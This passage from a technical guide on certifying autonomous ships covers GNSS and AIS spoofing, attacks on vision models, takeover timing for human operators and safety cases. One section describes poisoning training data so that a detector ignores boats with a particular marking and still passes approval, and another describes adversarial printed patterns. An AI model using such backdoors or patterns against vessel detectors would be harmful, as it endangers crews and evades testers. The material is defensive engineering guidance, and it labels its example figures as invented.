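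Errors in GNSS time can cause a similar problem. If the camera uses its own clock and the heading is timestamped with GNSS time, a two-second error in the GNSS time shifts the compass bearings during a turn, just as a late heading would. This shift can be as large as the entire 1° error limit. In the survey, 7% of respondents had seen a wrong time on equipment that SOLAS requires.

The camera's operating limits can also depend on GNSS. If the software calculates the sun's height from position and time, an east-west jump of 6,300 kilometres in the reported position near the equator shifts the calculated solar time by almost four hours. The camera could then shut down in full daylight or keep running after sunset. A simple light sensor would prevent this.

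An assessor should ask for a diagram that shows every use of GNSS position, speed and time. During a trial, the tester can disconnect the receiver, then replace its output with a drifting position, and record which instruments change. This does not require transmitting a false radio signal, which would endanger other ships and is generally illegal. If the tests show that every position source depends on GNSS, the owner needs to add one that does not. ESA lists several candidates, including radar positioning, inertial sensors and eLoran, a radio-navigation system with transmitters on land.

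### Ships that exist only on AIS

False AIS data can also lead a ship off its route, even when GNSS is unaffected. INTERTANKO's *GNSS Man-made Interference*, a presentation by the tanker owners' association, describes a false AIS target that moved like a real ship. Avoiding it would have taken a tanker into Iranian waters. The lack of a radar echo and a check through binoculars showed that the target was false.

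On an uncrewed ship, a camera has to replace the binoculars. The planner cannot delete every AIS target that has no radar echo, because a real ship may be behind a headland, and waves can hide a small boat from the radar. A better rule considers whether the radar and camera should be able to detect the target. If AIS reports a 200-metre tanker three miles away in clear weather and neither sensor detects it for a minute, the software can mark it as doubtful and alert the operator. The ship can still keep well clear of the reported position where there is room, but it should not enter shallow water or another state's territory to do so.

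Tests should also cover the reverse case, in which the camera and radar detect a ship that AIS places two miles away. The planner should use the detected position for collision avoidance. Otherwise a false AIS position could override a correct one.

### Altered pictures and corrupted training data

Researchers have fooled image-recognition networks by slightly changing pixels and by placing printed patterns in front of the camera. Most of these experiments used everyday objects or road signs, but in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023), Walter, Barrett and Tam attacked the AI of a real maritime autonomous system. They found it vulnerable to attacks ranging from corrupted training data to printed patterns.

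An attacker must reach the video stream to change individual pixels, so protecting the cable and network helps. These protections do not stop an attacker from putting a pattern on a boat, which requires no access to the ship, but distance limits the pattern's effect. When a 10-metre boat spans ten pixels, each pixel covers a metre, and finer details disappear. At that range, plain grey paint may hide the boat better than an elaborate pattern.

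One defence is to include altered pictures in training. This can make a network more resistant to similar alterations, but attackers may use others, and the network often becomes less accurate on ordinary pictures. The following invented results show why the tester should measure accuracy on both altered and ordinary pictures.

| Model | Ordinary boats missed | Altered boats missed |
|---|---|---|
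| Without the defence | 1% | 40% |
| With the defence | 1.5% | 12% |

If one boat in 10,000 carries such a pattern, the defence raises the overall miss rate from about 1% to 1.5%. It reduces total misses only if more than about one boat in 57 carries the pattern. A coastal cargo ship would do better to rely on radar, which the pattern does not affect. A patrol boat, whose opponents have a reason to hide, might need the defence anyway. The authority should compare the two models on the same boats and, if the maker adopts the defence, repeat the full accuracy test.

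Corrupted training data are harder to find. An attacker could add pictures that teach the network to ignore any boat with a certain marking. The network would perform normally in the approval test, because the test pictures do not contain the marking. If 100 of 100,000 vessel labels are corrupt, a check of 1,000 random labels has a 37% chance of finding none of them. Even if the checker finds one, it may look like an ordinary mistake.

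The maker can reduce the risk by recording where each picture came from, keeping checksums of the collection, and limiting who can change labels. Pictures from a public source deserve more checks than those from the maker's own voyages. IMO's guidelines already recommend that companies control the security of their software and hardware suppliers, and an Administration could reasonably extend this to suppliers of data and pretrained networks.

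### When the link to shore fails or an intruder controls it

A remote operations centre can take control of a ship whose software has failed, but an intruder in the centre could misuse the same controls. The MASS Code requires early detection of a security breach and a separate mechanism for safely isolating the centre and shutting down its communications and control. The ship then enters a fallback state, or control passes to another location, which may be on board. The ship may reconnect to the centre only after someone has restored and checked the centre's security. The ship security plan must state who takes control and how communication resumes.

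If a security incident cuts the link altogether, the ship should enter a suitable fallback state and be able to stay in it until secure control returns. Under the Code, the link should keep its full capacity after any single failure and give important data priority if capacity falls. Onboard systems and the centre should accept data only from authenticated sources.

The shutdown mechanism in these provisions has to be separate because an intruder may be able to block the command to isolate the centre if it travels over the same link and through the same accounts. The mechanism could use another radio channel with its own credentials, or the ship could trigger it when the centre fails a regular authentication check. But a sensitive trigger lets an attacker force the ship into its fallback state just by disturbing the link. The owner has to choose a waiting time that tolerates ordinary interruptions,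 while accounting for the roughly 430 metres the ship travels each minute at 14 knots.

A ship can also lose GNSS and its shore link at the same time. In the Royal Institute of Navigation's survey, 33% of respondents reported problems with satellite communications during GNSS interference. A ship whose fallback is to follow a GNSS track while an operator warns nearby ships would then lose both its position and contact with its operator. The trials should therefore disconnect GNSS and the shore link together and check that the ship can still leave the traffic using radar and its own sensors. The tester should keep both disconnected for hours, as in the longer episodes in the Gulf, to check that the ship stays safe after leaving the traffic.

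### Patching quickly without losing the evidence

Security specialists want to install a patch as soon as possible, while an approving authority wants the ship to stay as it was when tested. IMO's guidelines call for regular software updates. The MASS Code, however, requires an additional survey for a major modification to autonomous or remote functions. Its examples include updates that may affect the compatibility, security or stability of software, which could cover almost any security patch.

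Delaying a security patch may leave a fault in the shore link that lets an intruder steer the ship, but rushing one may slow the camera's computer, so that detections arrive two seconds late. The owner can ease this trade-off by keeping the frozen model separate from the software that handles communications and logins. The Administration can then agree in advance which patches may be installed immediately and which tests must accompany them.

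For a patch that does not change the model, the maker could run the model on 10,000 stored images before and after the update. If the model's checksum and every output are the same, the accuracy evidence still applies to the functions tested. The maker must also measure the delay under full load and repeat a few collision-avoidance runs on the type of computer the ship uses. If any output changes, the patch needs the fuller review required for model changes.

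Until the tests are complete, the crew can often close the weakness in another way, for example by disconnecting remote maintenance or keeping the ship in port. The approval conditions should list these temporary measures and how long each may last. If a measure disables a function the ship needs at sea, such as remote supervision, the ship must either operate within the limits for sailing without it or wait for the patch.

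## Designing and testing the human operator's role

A human supervisor is a safeguard only if they can notice an error, work out what to do and take control in time. If an owner whose detector misses too many boats promises that an operator will spot the boats it misses, the Administration should ask for measurements, as it would for any other claim about accuracy.

### What the MASS Code asks of people

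Under IMO's MASS Code, a human master is responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and should have the means to intervene. The master may work on board or in a remote operations centre (ROC), but should be on board if anyone else is. Command can pass from one master to another during a voyage, as long as only one is responsible at a time.

The crew and remote operators who manage the ship should be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise it and override it. They should always be prepared to take over its tasks and have "ample time and sufficient information" to do so. According to the navigation chapter, the override should also be simple to operate, immediate, and independent of the system it controls.

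An operator needs ample time to understand the situation as well as an immediate override. Control can pass to a person in a second, but that person may need two minutes to find out what the ship is doing. An operator who presses the override as soon as an alarm sounds could cancel a correct avoiding turn. A sensible design continues the current manoeuvre until the operator gives a new order. To test whether the override is independent of the planner, the tester can freeze the planner's computer and check that the operator can still steer. An override button that exists only on the planner's screen would fail this test.

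A ROC may operate several ships, but each ship needs its own minimum safe manning document for the centre, and every Administration that issued one must approve a joint watchkeeping plan. The Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator, but it warns that adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require reviewing the assumptions behind the approval.

The manning chapter does not limit how many ships one master may command. But in an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to control the ship until the emergency is over. A master with four ships could be occupied with one for hours, so the plan should name who takes command of the other three and allow time for the handover.

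### Degrees of oversight in the Bureau Veritas note

Bureau Veritas guidance note NI692 grades automation from A0, where a person controls everything, to A4, where the system acts alone and informs the operator only in an emergency. It grades the human's role on a second scale.

| Degree | Who starts an action | Does a person monitor it? | Can a person control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1, in the loop | The person | Yes | Yes |
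| H2, on the loop | The system | Yes | Yes |
| H3, out of the loop | The system | No | Yes |
| H4, behind the loop | The system | No | No, only a review after an incident |

H4 cannot meet the MASS Code's navigation requirements, because people must always be able to take over. It also conflicts with the note's own recommendation that operators be able to halt, shut down or override the system at any time.

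The note is more specific than the Code about overconfidence. It suggests regular training on the system's limitations, automatic warnings for high-risk decisions, human cross-checks of critical outputs, and monitoring of how much operators rely on the system. However, it covers many kinds of machine learning, including software that finds corrosion, and shutting down a navigation system at sea may be riskier than shutting down that software. For example, shutting down a faulty camera removes part of the lookout, so the shutdown procedure must specify what replaces it.

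### Turning "ample time" into seconds

Neither document gives a takeover time, so the applicant has to derive one. Suppose an autonomous cargo ship meets another head-on, each making 15 knots. When they are three miles apart, the planner finds no acceptable manoeuvre and alerts the operator. The ships are closing at 30 knots, so they will collide in six minutes.

The calculation works backwards from the collision. If the ship turns at 30 degrees a minute, a 60° turn takes two minutes. With the other ship holding its course, the turn must begin three minutes before the collision for the ships to pass half a mile apart, or five minutes before for a full mile. Filtering and transmission delay the alarm by another 20 seconds. What remains is the operator's time:

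*Operator's time = time to collision − alarm delay − time needed for the turn*

| Distance when the system needs help | Time to collision | Operator's time to pass half a mile clear | Operator's time to pass one mile clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 miles | 6 minutes | 160 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 4 miles | 8 minutes | 280 seconds | 160 seconds |
| 6 miles | 12 minutes | 520 seconds | 400 seconds |

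The operator might need 90 seconds to understand the situation, 45 to decide, and 15 to take control and give the order, or 150 seconds in all. If this process starts at a range of three miles, the order comes with ten seconds to spare for passing at half a mile, but nearly two minutes too late for passing at one mile.

Even for the half-mile pass, the turn starts very late. The collision-avoidance trials described earlier used an illustrative limit of six minutes before collision for starting a turn. To meet that limit, the system must call the operator 530 seconds before the collision, when the ships are about 4.4 miles apart. The requirement could then be that, at closing speeds up to 30 knots, the system calls the operator at 4.5 miles or more, and operators give a correct order within 150 seconds in at least 95% of takeovers.

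The calculation covers only problems that the system recognises. If the detector misses a fishing boat, the operator's time starts when he or she happens to notice it.

### Measuring takeover times

The 150-second response time is an assumption until the owner has measured it. A time from another ship or simulator is a weak substitute, because the result depends on the display, the traffic, the operator's training and what the operator was doing before the alarm. Under the Code, remote operators should actively take part in validating the system in realistic scenarios before certification. These trials are a good opportunity to time them.

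Test participants should be people who will do the job, since the system's developers already know how it fails. Each session should last a full watch and contain few events. The tester varies the number of ships and the warning time, and records when the operator first responds, when the operator gives the first correct order, and how close the ships come. Some sessions should include a boat that the tester has deleted from the detector's output but left in the camera picture.

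In this invented example, 20 operators each complete three takeovers and face one deleted boat while supervising one ship, and do the same while supervising three ships.

| | One ship | Three ships |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers after an alarm | 60 | 60 |
| Median time to a correct order | 85 seconds | 115 seconds |
| Takeovers that took more than 150 seconds | 1 | 9 |
| Deleted boats noticed in time | 14 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

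Both medians are well within the limit, so a report that gave only medians would not show the failure with three ships, where 15% of the takeovers were late. The result for one ship does not prove that at most 5% of takeovers are late, because with one late takeover in 60, the true rate could be nearly 8%. Showing this with 95% confidence requires 59 independent takeovers with none late, or 93 with one late. Three takeovers by the same person are not fully independent, so the test needs more operators or more takeovers than that.

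The results for the deleted boats can be used to estimate how much the supervisor reduces risk. Operators of one ship overlooked six of 20 boats, and the true share could be as high as 51%. An owner could therefore reasonably claim that supervision halves the risk from boats the system misses, but would need a much better result to claim a tenfold reduction.

Such tests take a long time because the events have to be rare. An operator who gets a fault every ten minutes will expect the next one and react faster than on an ordinary night. With one deleted boat per four-hour watch, 59 trials take 236 hours of simulator time. Even then, participants know they are being tested, so the owner should compare the results with takeover times logged in service.

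### How supervision gets worse with time

People who watch for rare events tend to detect fewer of them as time passes, often within the first half hour. The Code says that watchkeeping duties should be designed to maintain attentiveness, but it doesn't say how. Designers could give the operator real work that requires looking at the traffic, such as confirming each new ship's type before the planner accepts it. The tester should place some faults in the last hour of a night watch, because operators would be at their best in a test at ten in the morning.

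Over-reliance is harder to detect because it looks like good cooperation as long as the system is right. Suppose the camera misses 5% of boats, and so does a lookout working without it. An owner who assumes that their misses are independent would expect the two together to miss 0.25% of boats. But if the lookout has come to trust the camera and overlooks half of the boats the camera misses, together they miss 2.5%. This is half the rate of either alone, but ten times the rate the owner expected.

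A tester can measure an operator's reliance on the system by having it make wrong suggestions and counting how many the operator accepts. An operator who accepts 12 of 20 wrong suggestions is no longer checking them properly. The overall acceptance rate is not enough to show this, because an operator who accepts 98% of all suggestions may have a good system.

If most takeover alarms are false, operators will learn to cancel them before looking. Suppose each ship needs a takeover once a week, and its alarm also sounds falsely once in every four-hour watch. That makes 42 false alarms for each genuine one. Tests with mostly genuine alarms cannot reveal this habit, so some sessions need the same proportion of false alarms as the ship will produce in service.

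Operators also lose ship-handling skill if the software does all the steering. Remote operators need qualifications no lower than the STCW standard, plus extra training for remote work. But the Code also lets an Administration count remote experience as sea service when renewing a certificate. An operator could therefore renew a certificate after years in which the software made nearly every turn. Regular manual steering in quiet waters and simulator drills in heavy traffic would help. The owner should repeat the takeover test with operators who have been supervising for a year, because testing newly trained operators reveals little about skill loss.

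### The grounding of the *NCL Salten*

A conventional watch can also fail. On 22 May 2025, the 135-metre container ship *NCL Salten* failed to turn in a fjord near Trondheim and ran aground at about 16 knots. Schuler reports in *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home* (2025) that the ship stopped seven metres from a cabin. The second officer, who was alone on watch, admitted falling asleep and was charged with negligent navigation.

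The ship had a bridge navigational watch alarm, which sounds if the officer shows no sign of activity for a set time. The Norwegian Maritime Authority inspected the ship after the grounding and found the alarm switched off, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025). The safety management system also fell short of requirements. Maritime Danmark's *Flere alvorlige fejl om bord på NCL Salten* cites the authority's report that the alarm was off before and during the grounding. Baird Maritime's *Norwegian probe reveals containership's bridge alarms had been switched off* points out that this supports the second officer's statement that no alarm sounded.

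A spokesperson for the authority said the accident might not have happened if the alarm had been on. Whether the alarm would have prevented it depends partly on the interval setting. IMO's standard allows 3 to 12 minutes, and a ship at 16 knots covers 3.2 nautical miles in 12 minutes, a long distance in a fjord. These findings come from a port-state inspection, which checks a ship's condition and management, and do not establish why the officer fell asleep or who switched off the alarm.

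The same combination had occurred on the *Kairit*, according to the *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025) by Malta's Marine Safety Investigation Unit (MSIU). The chief officer sent the other watchkeeper on a routine safety check and fell asleep in a chair. When the master came to the bridge, the ship was 1.5 miles off course and heading for the Danish coast. Alarms were ringing, the chief officer was still asleep, and the watch alarm was off. The master corrected the course.

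Ordinary software, without machine learning, could have compared the *NCL Salten*'s position with its planned route and raised an alarm when the ship missed its turn. A camera that recognises ships would not have prevented the grounding, since no other ship was involved. A crew could probably switch off a machine lookout, as it can a watch alarm, so the system should report to the master and the company when someone disables it.

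### Should a machine lookout add to the human one or replace it?

The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), the shipowner Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and its navigation subsidiary Avikus are studying a "conditional unmanned bridge". It would leave the bridge of a 325,000-tonne ore carrier empty in the open ocean when defined conditions are met. According to ABS's announcement, *ABS, Polaris Shipping, HHI & AVIKUS Sign Agreement for Unmanned Bridge* (The Maritime Executive, June 2026), Polaris will derive human response times from real crew operations, while ABS will review the concept's safety and identify gaps in the rules. The agreement only starts the study, so it is not yet evidence that the arrangement is safe.

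The case for leaving the bridge unmanned in open ocean is that lone watchkeepers are a known weakness and software does not fall asleep. After a fatal collision in the Baltic, Britain's chief accident inspector, Andrew Moll, called the case "one of many" in which investigators had found watchkeepers alone at night (see gCaptain's *UK Issues Investigation Report on Fatal Scot Carrier Collision in Baltic Sea*). An ore carrier also spends long periods where traffic is light. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* mentions fewer labour hours as a second potential benefit. Officers might be more alert near the coast if the owner used those hours for rest, but not if the owner used them to cut the crew.

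The counterargument is that a machine removes some errors but introduces others. The Nautical Institute, a professional body for seafarers, reached a similar conclusion about ship technology in general in its STEER project, which reviewed 471 casualties from 2005 to 2025. The Maritime Executive's *Seafarer Experience Must Shape Maritime Technology* (2026) gives the main figures. In 43.1% of the cases, at least one human-factor cause was related to equipment and workplace conditions. Technology was the direct cause in 35 cases, and safety management had failed in 89% of those. Crews misused, misunderstood or ignored the equipment more often than the hardware failed.

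These figures and the *NCL Salten* inspection suggest that an owner with poor safety management will not solve the problem by buying a camera. The figures do not show that machine lookouts are dangerous, because casualty records leave out the accidents that technology prevented and the published findings do not compare human and machine lookouts. In The Nautical Institute's *We call on seafarers worldwide to share their views on technology*, David Patraiko, the institute's director of projects, says that technology must support professional judgement. Stig Ole Johnsen, an editor of the book *Safety by Design*, argues in The Maritime Executive's *Book Review* that removing people does not by itself make ships safe, and that designers have to start from the work operators actually do.

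An officer on call can help in only some encounters. Suppose the officer needs ten minutes to wake, reach the bridge, understand the situation and give an order. With the same alarm delay and five-minute turn as before, the system must call the officer when a large ship closing at 30 knots is 7.7 miles away. Radar is required to detect such a ship at 11 miles, which is early enough, although a loaded ore carrier turns more slowly and would need a larger margin. The required detection range for a small boat is only 3.4 miles, which leaves 11 minutes at a closing speed of 18 knots. The officer's order would come about one minute before collision, too late for the turn, so the system would have to avoid small boats by itself.

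For now, the case for adding machine lookouts is stronger than the case for replacing human ones. An extra lookout can reduce the number of missed vessels even if it is mediocre, provided that it doesn't make the officer careless, while a replacement has to be good enough alone. Light traffic makes replacement less risky but also makes its safety harder to prove, because a ship that meets two vessels a day would need about four years to collect 3,000 encounters. Polaris and its partners could start collecting them across the fleet now, with the officer still on the bridge, and record what the officer and the software each missed.

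### Four ways to divide the work

The amount of protection that oversight gives depends on where the person is and what else they have to do.

| Arrangement | What oversight can catch | What it tends to miss | Fault to inject in a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software advises, officer steers | Bad advice about vessels the officer has seen independently | Boats that neither the software nor the officer has noticed | A suggested turn towards a boat visible through the window |
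| Software steers, officer on the bridge | Wrong turns and missed boats, if the officer is keeping a proper lookout | Errors late in a quiet watch | A boat deleted from the detections but left in view |
| Software steers, officer on call | Problems that the system reports early enough | Every error that raises no alarm | A call at four in the morning, with the officer asleep in the cabin |
| One remote operator for several ships | Reported problems, one at a time | Missed boats on ships the operator is not watching | An alarm on a second ship while the operator is busy with the first |

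If an advisory system shows its suggested manoeuvre first, the officer may look only for reasons to accept it. The tester can compare this design with one in which the officer marks the dangerous ships before seeing the advice. The second design is slower, so the tester should also check that the officer still acts in time.

It is hard for an officer watching the software steer to tell a late turn from one that is about to begin. The display can help by showing when the next turn is planned. If that time passes and the ship is still on its old course, the officer has a clear reason to intervene. The tester can delay the turn by one, two and three minutes and record when the officer takes over.

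Tests of the officer on call should run from the call in the cabin to the first correct order, because timing only from arrival on the bridge would leave out most of the delay. Some calls should wake the officer from deep sleep, even if an owner objects, because the system will do so in service and people often think poorly in the first minutes after waking.

The difficulty for a remote operator grows quickly with the number of ships. Suppose each ship needs the operator's full attention for one five-minute period an hour, at random times. When one ship raises an alarm, the chance that the operator is busy with another is 8% with two ships, 23% with four and 35% with six. A busy operator will need another 150 seconds on average to finish, which is all the time allowed for the takeover.

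Problems also tend to affect several ships at once, because a fog bank or GNSS interference can reach every ship in the same strait within minutes. Under the Code, stations that serve several ships should sort alerts by ship and be able to transfer a ship's alerts to another station. Transferring them helps only if someone at the other station is free. An owner who plans for one operator per four ships should test an hour in which all four need help, with only as many reserve operators as the centre will actually have.

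For the three ships the operator is not looking at, this arrangement is closer to Bureau Veritas' H3 than to H2, in which a person monitors the system, although it may look like H2 on paper. The approval documents should describe what the operator does minute by minute, and the Administration should use that description to decide how much credit to give for supervision.

### What the operator needs to see

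To check a detection, the operator needs the original image at full resolution, because a boat ten pixels long becomes unrecognisable if the display shrinks the image. The operator should be able to select the detection and see an enlarged view, a few seconds of video, the radar echo and any AIS message for the same bearing. If the sensors disagree, the display should show which of them detected the vessel.

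The operator needs a view that does not depend on the detector to find boats it has missed. If the screen shows only a chart with detected vessels on it, missed boats will not appear. Boxes drawn over live video can distract the operator from everything outside them, so the operator should be able to switch them off. The display can also highlight radar echoes that do not match any camera detection. This would reveal some missed boats, but not those that waves also hide from the radar.

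The display must also show the state of the system:

- **Sensors:** which are working, and the age of each picture and bearing. A frozen image of calm sea looks much like a live one, so a clock or moving marker should come from the camera itself.
- **Limits:** whether each system is inside its operational design domain, and how close the ship is to leaving its operational envelope.
- **Intentions:** the next planned turn, the vessel it is meant to avoid, and the expected passing distance.
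- **Control:** who has control at present, which functions the operator can take over, and whether the link to the ship is good enough.

The MASS Code calls for operators to know the state of the connection, where control lies and when the ship leaves its operational envelope. Bureau Veritas adds real-time evaluations of the model and visible controls for override, pause and emergency shutdown. A calibrated confidence score can also be useful.

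More information takes longer to read, so the tester should show operators correct and incorrect detections on different versions of the display and measure both their accuracy and their time. A version that raises the share of errors found from 60% to 80% but adds a minute to each check may suit an adviser in open water but be too slow for a takeover with 150 seconds available.

### Limiting the alarms

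Seafarers' complaints in the STEER findings include excessive alarms, and an autonomous ship can add many more. Under the Code, each situation should produce one alert if practicable. The alert should explain the consequences well enough for the operator to choose an action, and only the station responsible for the task should handle it. The master should receive alerts at all times.

When a ship enters a fog bank, the camera leaves its design domain, the ship loses a backup sensor, the planner reduces speed, and the ship moves closer to the edge of its operational envelope. Four systems could each sound an alarm, but a single message would be better: "Camera unavailable in fog. Slowing to 8 knots on radar and AIS. Act if a radar fails." The system should still log the events separately for investigators.

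The owner should set the limit on false alarms per operator instead of per ship. One false alarm in a four-hour watch may be tolerable for an operator with one ship, but at that rate an operator with four ships would get one every hour. The limit for takeover alarms has to be much stricter than the limit for routine messages. If each ship has one genuine takeover a week, even one false takeover alarm per ship each week would make half of all takeover alarms false.

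Makers can reduce the number of alarms by having the system wait longer before sounding them, but this leaves the operator less time to respond. Testers should therefore change the alarm filter together with the distance at which the system calls the operator.

The system also needs a backup for when nobody answers an alarm, as the unanswered alarm on the bridge of the *Kairit* shows. If the first operator does not respond within 30 seconds, the system can call a second one. The second operator still needs the full 150 seconds to understand the situation and act, so the ship has to raise the alarm a quarter of a mile earlier. The test should include an operator who does not respond at all.

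## Making the case for approval and keeping it valid in service

By now the applicant has a risk calculation, a coverage table, test results, simulator runs and takeover times, often from different people. An Administration could read them all without learning which result supports which requirement. An assurance case, often called a safety case, explains those connections in a structured argument with supporting evidence. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) requires the Submitter to summarise why the ship is equivalent to a conventional one and state that it meets the approval basis. An assurance case is a good form for that summary because each claim is linked to its evidence.

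### The six stages of AMLAS

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a six-stage process that the maker works through alongside development. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set it out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*.

1. **Scoping.** The maker describes the ship, its surroundings and the learned component, and records the safety requirements that the ship's hazard analysis assigns to the component. These do not mention machine learning yet. One might be to report fishing boats early enough to avoid them.
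2. **Requirements.** The maker turns them into measurable limits on performance, such as a miss rate, and on robustness, meaning the range of light, waves and weather in which the performance must hold.
3. **Data.** The maker specifies the data and collects separate sets for development, internal tests and final verification.
4. **Learning.** The developers train many candidate models, log the reasons for their choices and select one with the internal test set.
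5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the chosen model on new data and look for difficult but realistic cases.
6. **Deployment.** The maker installs the model on the ship's computers and checks that it still meets its requirements there.

At the end of each stage, the maker fills in an argument pattern, a template with blanks for the claim, its context and its evidence. If the maker finds a problem at one stage, they may have to return to an earlier one. AMLAS covers only the learned component and focuses on models that learn from labelled data before they enter service.

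Important details can get lost when the maker writes the measurable limits. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car's camera that must detect a stop sign in 95% of the pictures taken within 80 metres of the sign, report a false one in under 1% of pictures, and place signs to within 1.2 metres. They replace these three limits with one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. But a detector that finds only 90% of the signs and never raises a false alarm can score 0.90, although it misses twice as many signs as the requirement permits. They call for a justification that the target is sufficient, and an assessor should insist on seeing it. The bearing sensor's maker can avoid the problem by keeping separate limits.

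### A short case for the bearing sensor

Suppose the maker seeks approval for the invented coastal ship's sensor, which has the 60-degree lens and a model trained on both fishing boats and cargo ships. The top claim is that the sensor meets its safety requirements from the hazard analysis. For fishing boats, it may miss at most one encounter in 1,000, and its bearings must be accurate to 1°.

The claim holds only under stated conditions. The ship must be on its usual route by day, at up to 14 knots, with its radar working and its camera 20 metres above the water. Visibility must be at least five miles, waves no higher than 2.5 metres, and the ship's roll no more than 5°. The claim covers only the frozen model identified by a checksum, with the threshold and filter settings recorded in the case. The case also assumes that the hazard analysis produced the right requirements.

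The evidence in the table is invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The limits keep the risk tolerable | Hazard analysis and collision calculation | The calculation assumes that the radar misses only one in 100 of the boats that the camera misses |
| The data represent the conditions on the route | Coverage table, second labeller's check, split by vessel | The training set has only ten fishing boats in low sun and high waves |
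| The developers chose the model and threshold soundly | Development log and internal test | They tried 50 versions on the same internal test set |
| The frozen model meets the limits | One miss in 4,750 new encounters, and bearings within 0.9° of a surveyed reference | Only 48 encounters were in low sun and high waves. The camera missed none of them, but its miss rate there could still be 6% |
| The model still meets the limits on the ship | Hardware-in-the-loop tests and sea trials | No trial took place in waves above one metre |

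The safety case must also explain why these five sub-claims are enough to support the top claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote assurance templates for the UK's defence research laboratory, call such an explanation a side claim. Writing the side claim exposes a gap in the safety case, because no row of the table deals with false alarms.

### How an assessor attacks the case

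Bloomfield and colleagues use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim. Some defeaters are reasons to think the claim is false, such as a video of a trawler that the sensor missed. Others only weaken the support for the claim, for example by showing that the testers used the wrong lens.

An assessor can start with what the case leaves out. The context does not mention dirt on the lens, and someone wiped the lens every morning during the trials. On a ship without a crew, salt could build up for weeks, so the maker can repeat part of the test after one, ten and thirty days without cleaning. The assessor also needs to check the stated assumption about the hazard analysis. AMLAS takes the ship-level requirements as its starting point, so even a careful case for the sensor can rest on a hazard analysis that omitted kayaks.

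Next, the assessor checks where the evidence came from. Suppose that 3,800 of the 4,750 encounters took place on a sister ship with its camera ten metres higher. If the assessor rejects those encounters, one miss in the remaining 950 shows only that the miss rate is below about one in 200, five times the permitted rate. In their car example, Paterson and colleagues accept pictures from a different camera because its performance is comparable and its resolution identical. For a ship, the assessor should ask for a test showing that the two cameras are comparable.

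The table already records the doubt about the radar, but one camera miss is almost no evidence of how often the radar fails at the same time. The maker could collect 100 boats that the camera missed in high waves and count how many the radar missed too. If the radar missed ten of them instead of the assumed one, the collision rate could be nearly ten times the calculated rate. IMO calls for independent layers of protection in proportion to the risk, so the owner would have to add another layer or avoid high waves.

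The owner may instead argue that the remote operator will notice nine out of ten boats that the component misses. Hawkins and colleagues allow for human oversight when assigning requirements to the component, but they want the maker to consider automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. The invented simulator test described earlier supports a claim that operators notice only about half of the missed boats when supervising one ship, and about one in ten when supervising three.

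The maker can answer a doubt with more evidence, a narrower claim or a condition on the certificate. For example, the maker could exclude the combination of low sun and high waves from the operational design domain (ODD), as long as instruments can detect both.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

The people who write a safety case usually want approval and know the conclusion before they collect the evidence, so they may look mainly for results that support it and interpret unclear ones in its favour. Nancy Leveson, who introduced STPA, has criticised safety cases on these grounds and argues that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" had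 undermined its safety case.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the method can include a search for faults. Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the sources of doubt, and suggest writing a counter-case to try to refute the claim. They also held two workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates. These steps help, but a team that lists its own doubts may choose those it can answer. Methods for reducing bias are outside the scope of their study.

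Another reply is that a written argument is easier to challenge than a set of test reports, which is true if somebody independent has the time and authority to challenge it. Bias can also affect people who fill in checklists, and for learned ship detectors there is no established checklist to use instead.

The most effective protection is probably to fix the pass limits and the number of test encounters before anyone sees the results, so the maker cannot reword a claim to fit a poor result. The assessor should also read earlier versions of the case, because a maker that has not narrowed a single claim after a year of testing has probably not looked hard for problems.

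### Experience with these methods at sea

Paterson and colleagues report uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace. Experience with ships is more limited. In April 2026, Murali, a product safety engineer at Thales UK, presented an evaluation of AMLAS for naval cameras. The approach makes assurance stricter as people move from approving each action to supervising the system. It also includes health monitoring and watchdogs, which typically detect when a program has stopped responding. Such a watchdog would not react if the detector missed a boat, because the detector would still be running. The summary of the talk gives no results, so it is evidence that a manufacturer is trying the method, but not that the method makes cameras safer.

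In *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, a paper for the Royal Institution of Naval Architects, Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025) see a gap in assurance. Traditional methods assume that a system behaves repeatably or that people will control the risk, while most autonomous vessels so far have relied on case-by-case arguments within narrow limits. Barker and colleagues value AMLAS's structure but do not think it is ready for the highest safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, a general safety standard that demands more evidence as the risk increases.

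To fill the gap, the paper proposes adding IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that divides AI into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class 1, Class 2 needs additional methods, and no known method reduces the risk enough for Class 3. A camera-based neural network that does not learn in service and has radar as a backup falls into Class 2. A system that keeps learning at sea would typically be in Class 3, and the paper advises against relying on one alone for safety.

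This proposal fills only part of a real gap. Its worked example covers one property, how well the maker can specify the task. The criteria include data coverage and independent labellers, but the paper gives no required values, so an applicant would still have to derive its own miss rate. Some of the criticism also concerns matters that AMLAS leaves to standards for the whole system, which Hawkins and colleagues tell users to apply alongside it.

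*Assuring Safe Implementation of Decision Support Functionality based on Data-driven Methods* (2020), a conference paper on ship navigation, points out that rules can specify only part of what it takes to recognise objects. It therefore stresses testing the training data and telling users about the system's limitations.

Barker and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to "crawl, walk, run", starting with little autonomy in narrow conditions and extending both as evidence accumulates. The bearing sensor could advise officers on crewed ships for its first years, so that the maker could record thousands of encounters before the sensor influences the steering.

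### When an approved system needs a new audit

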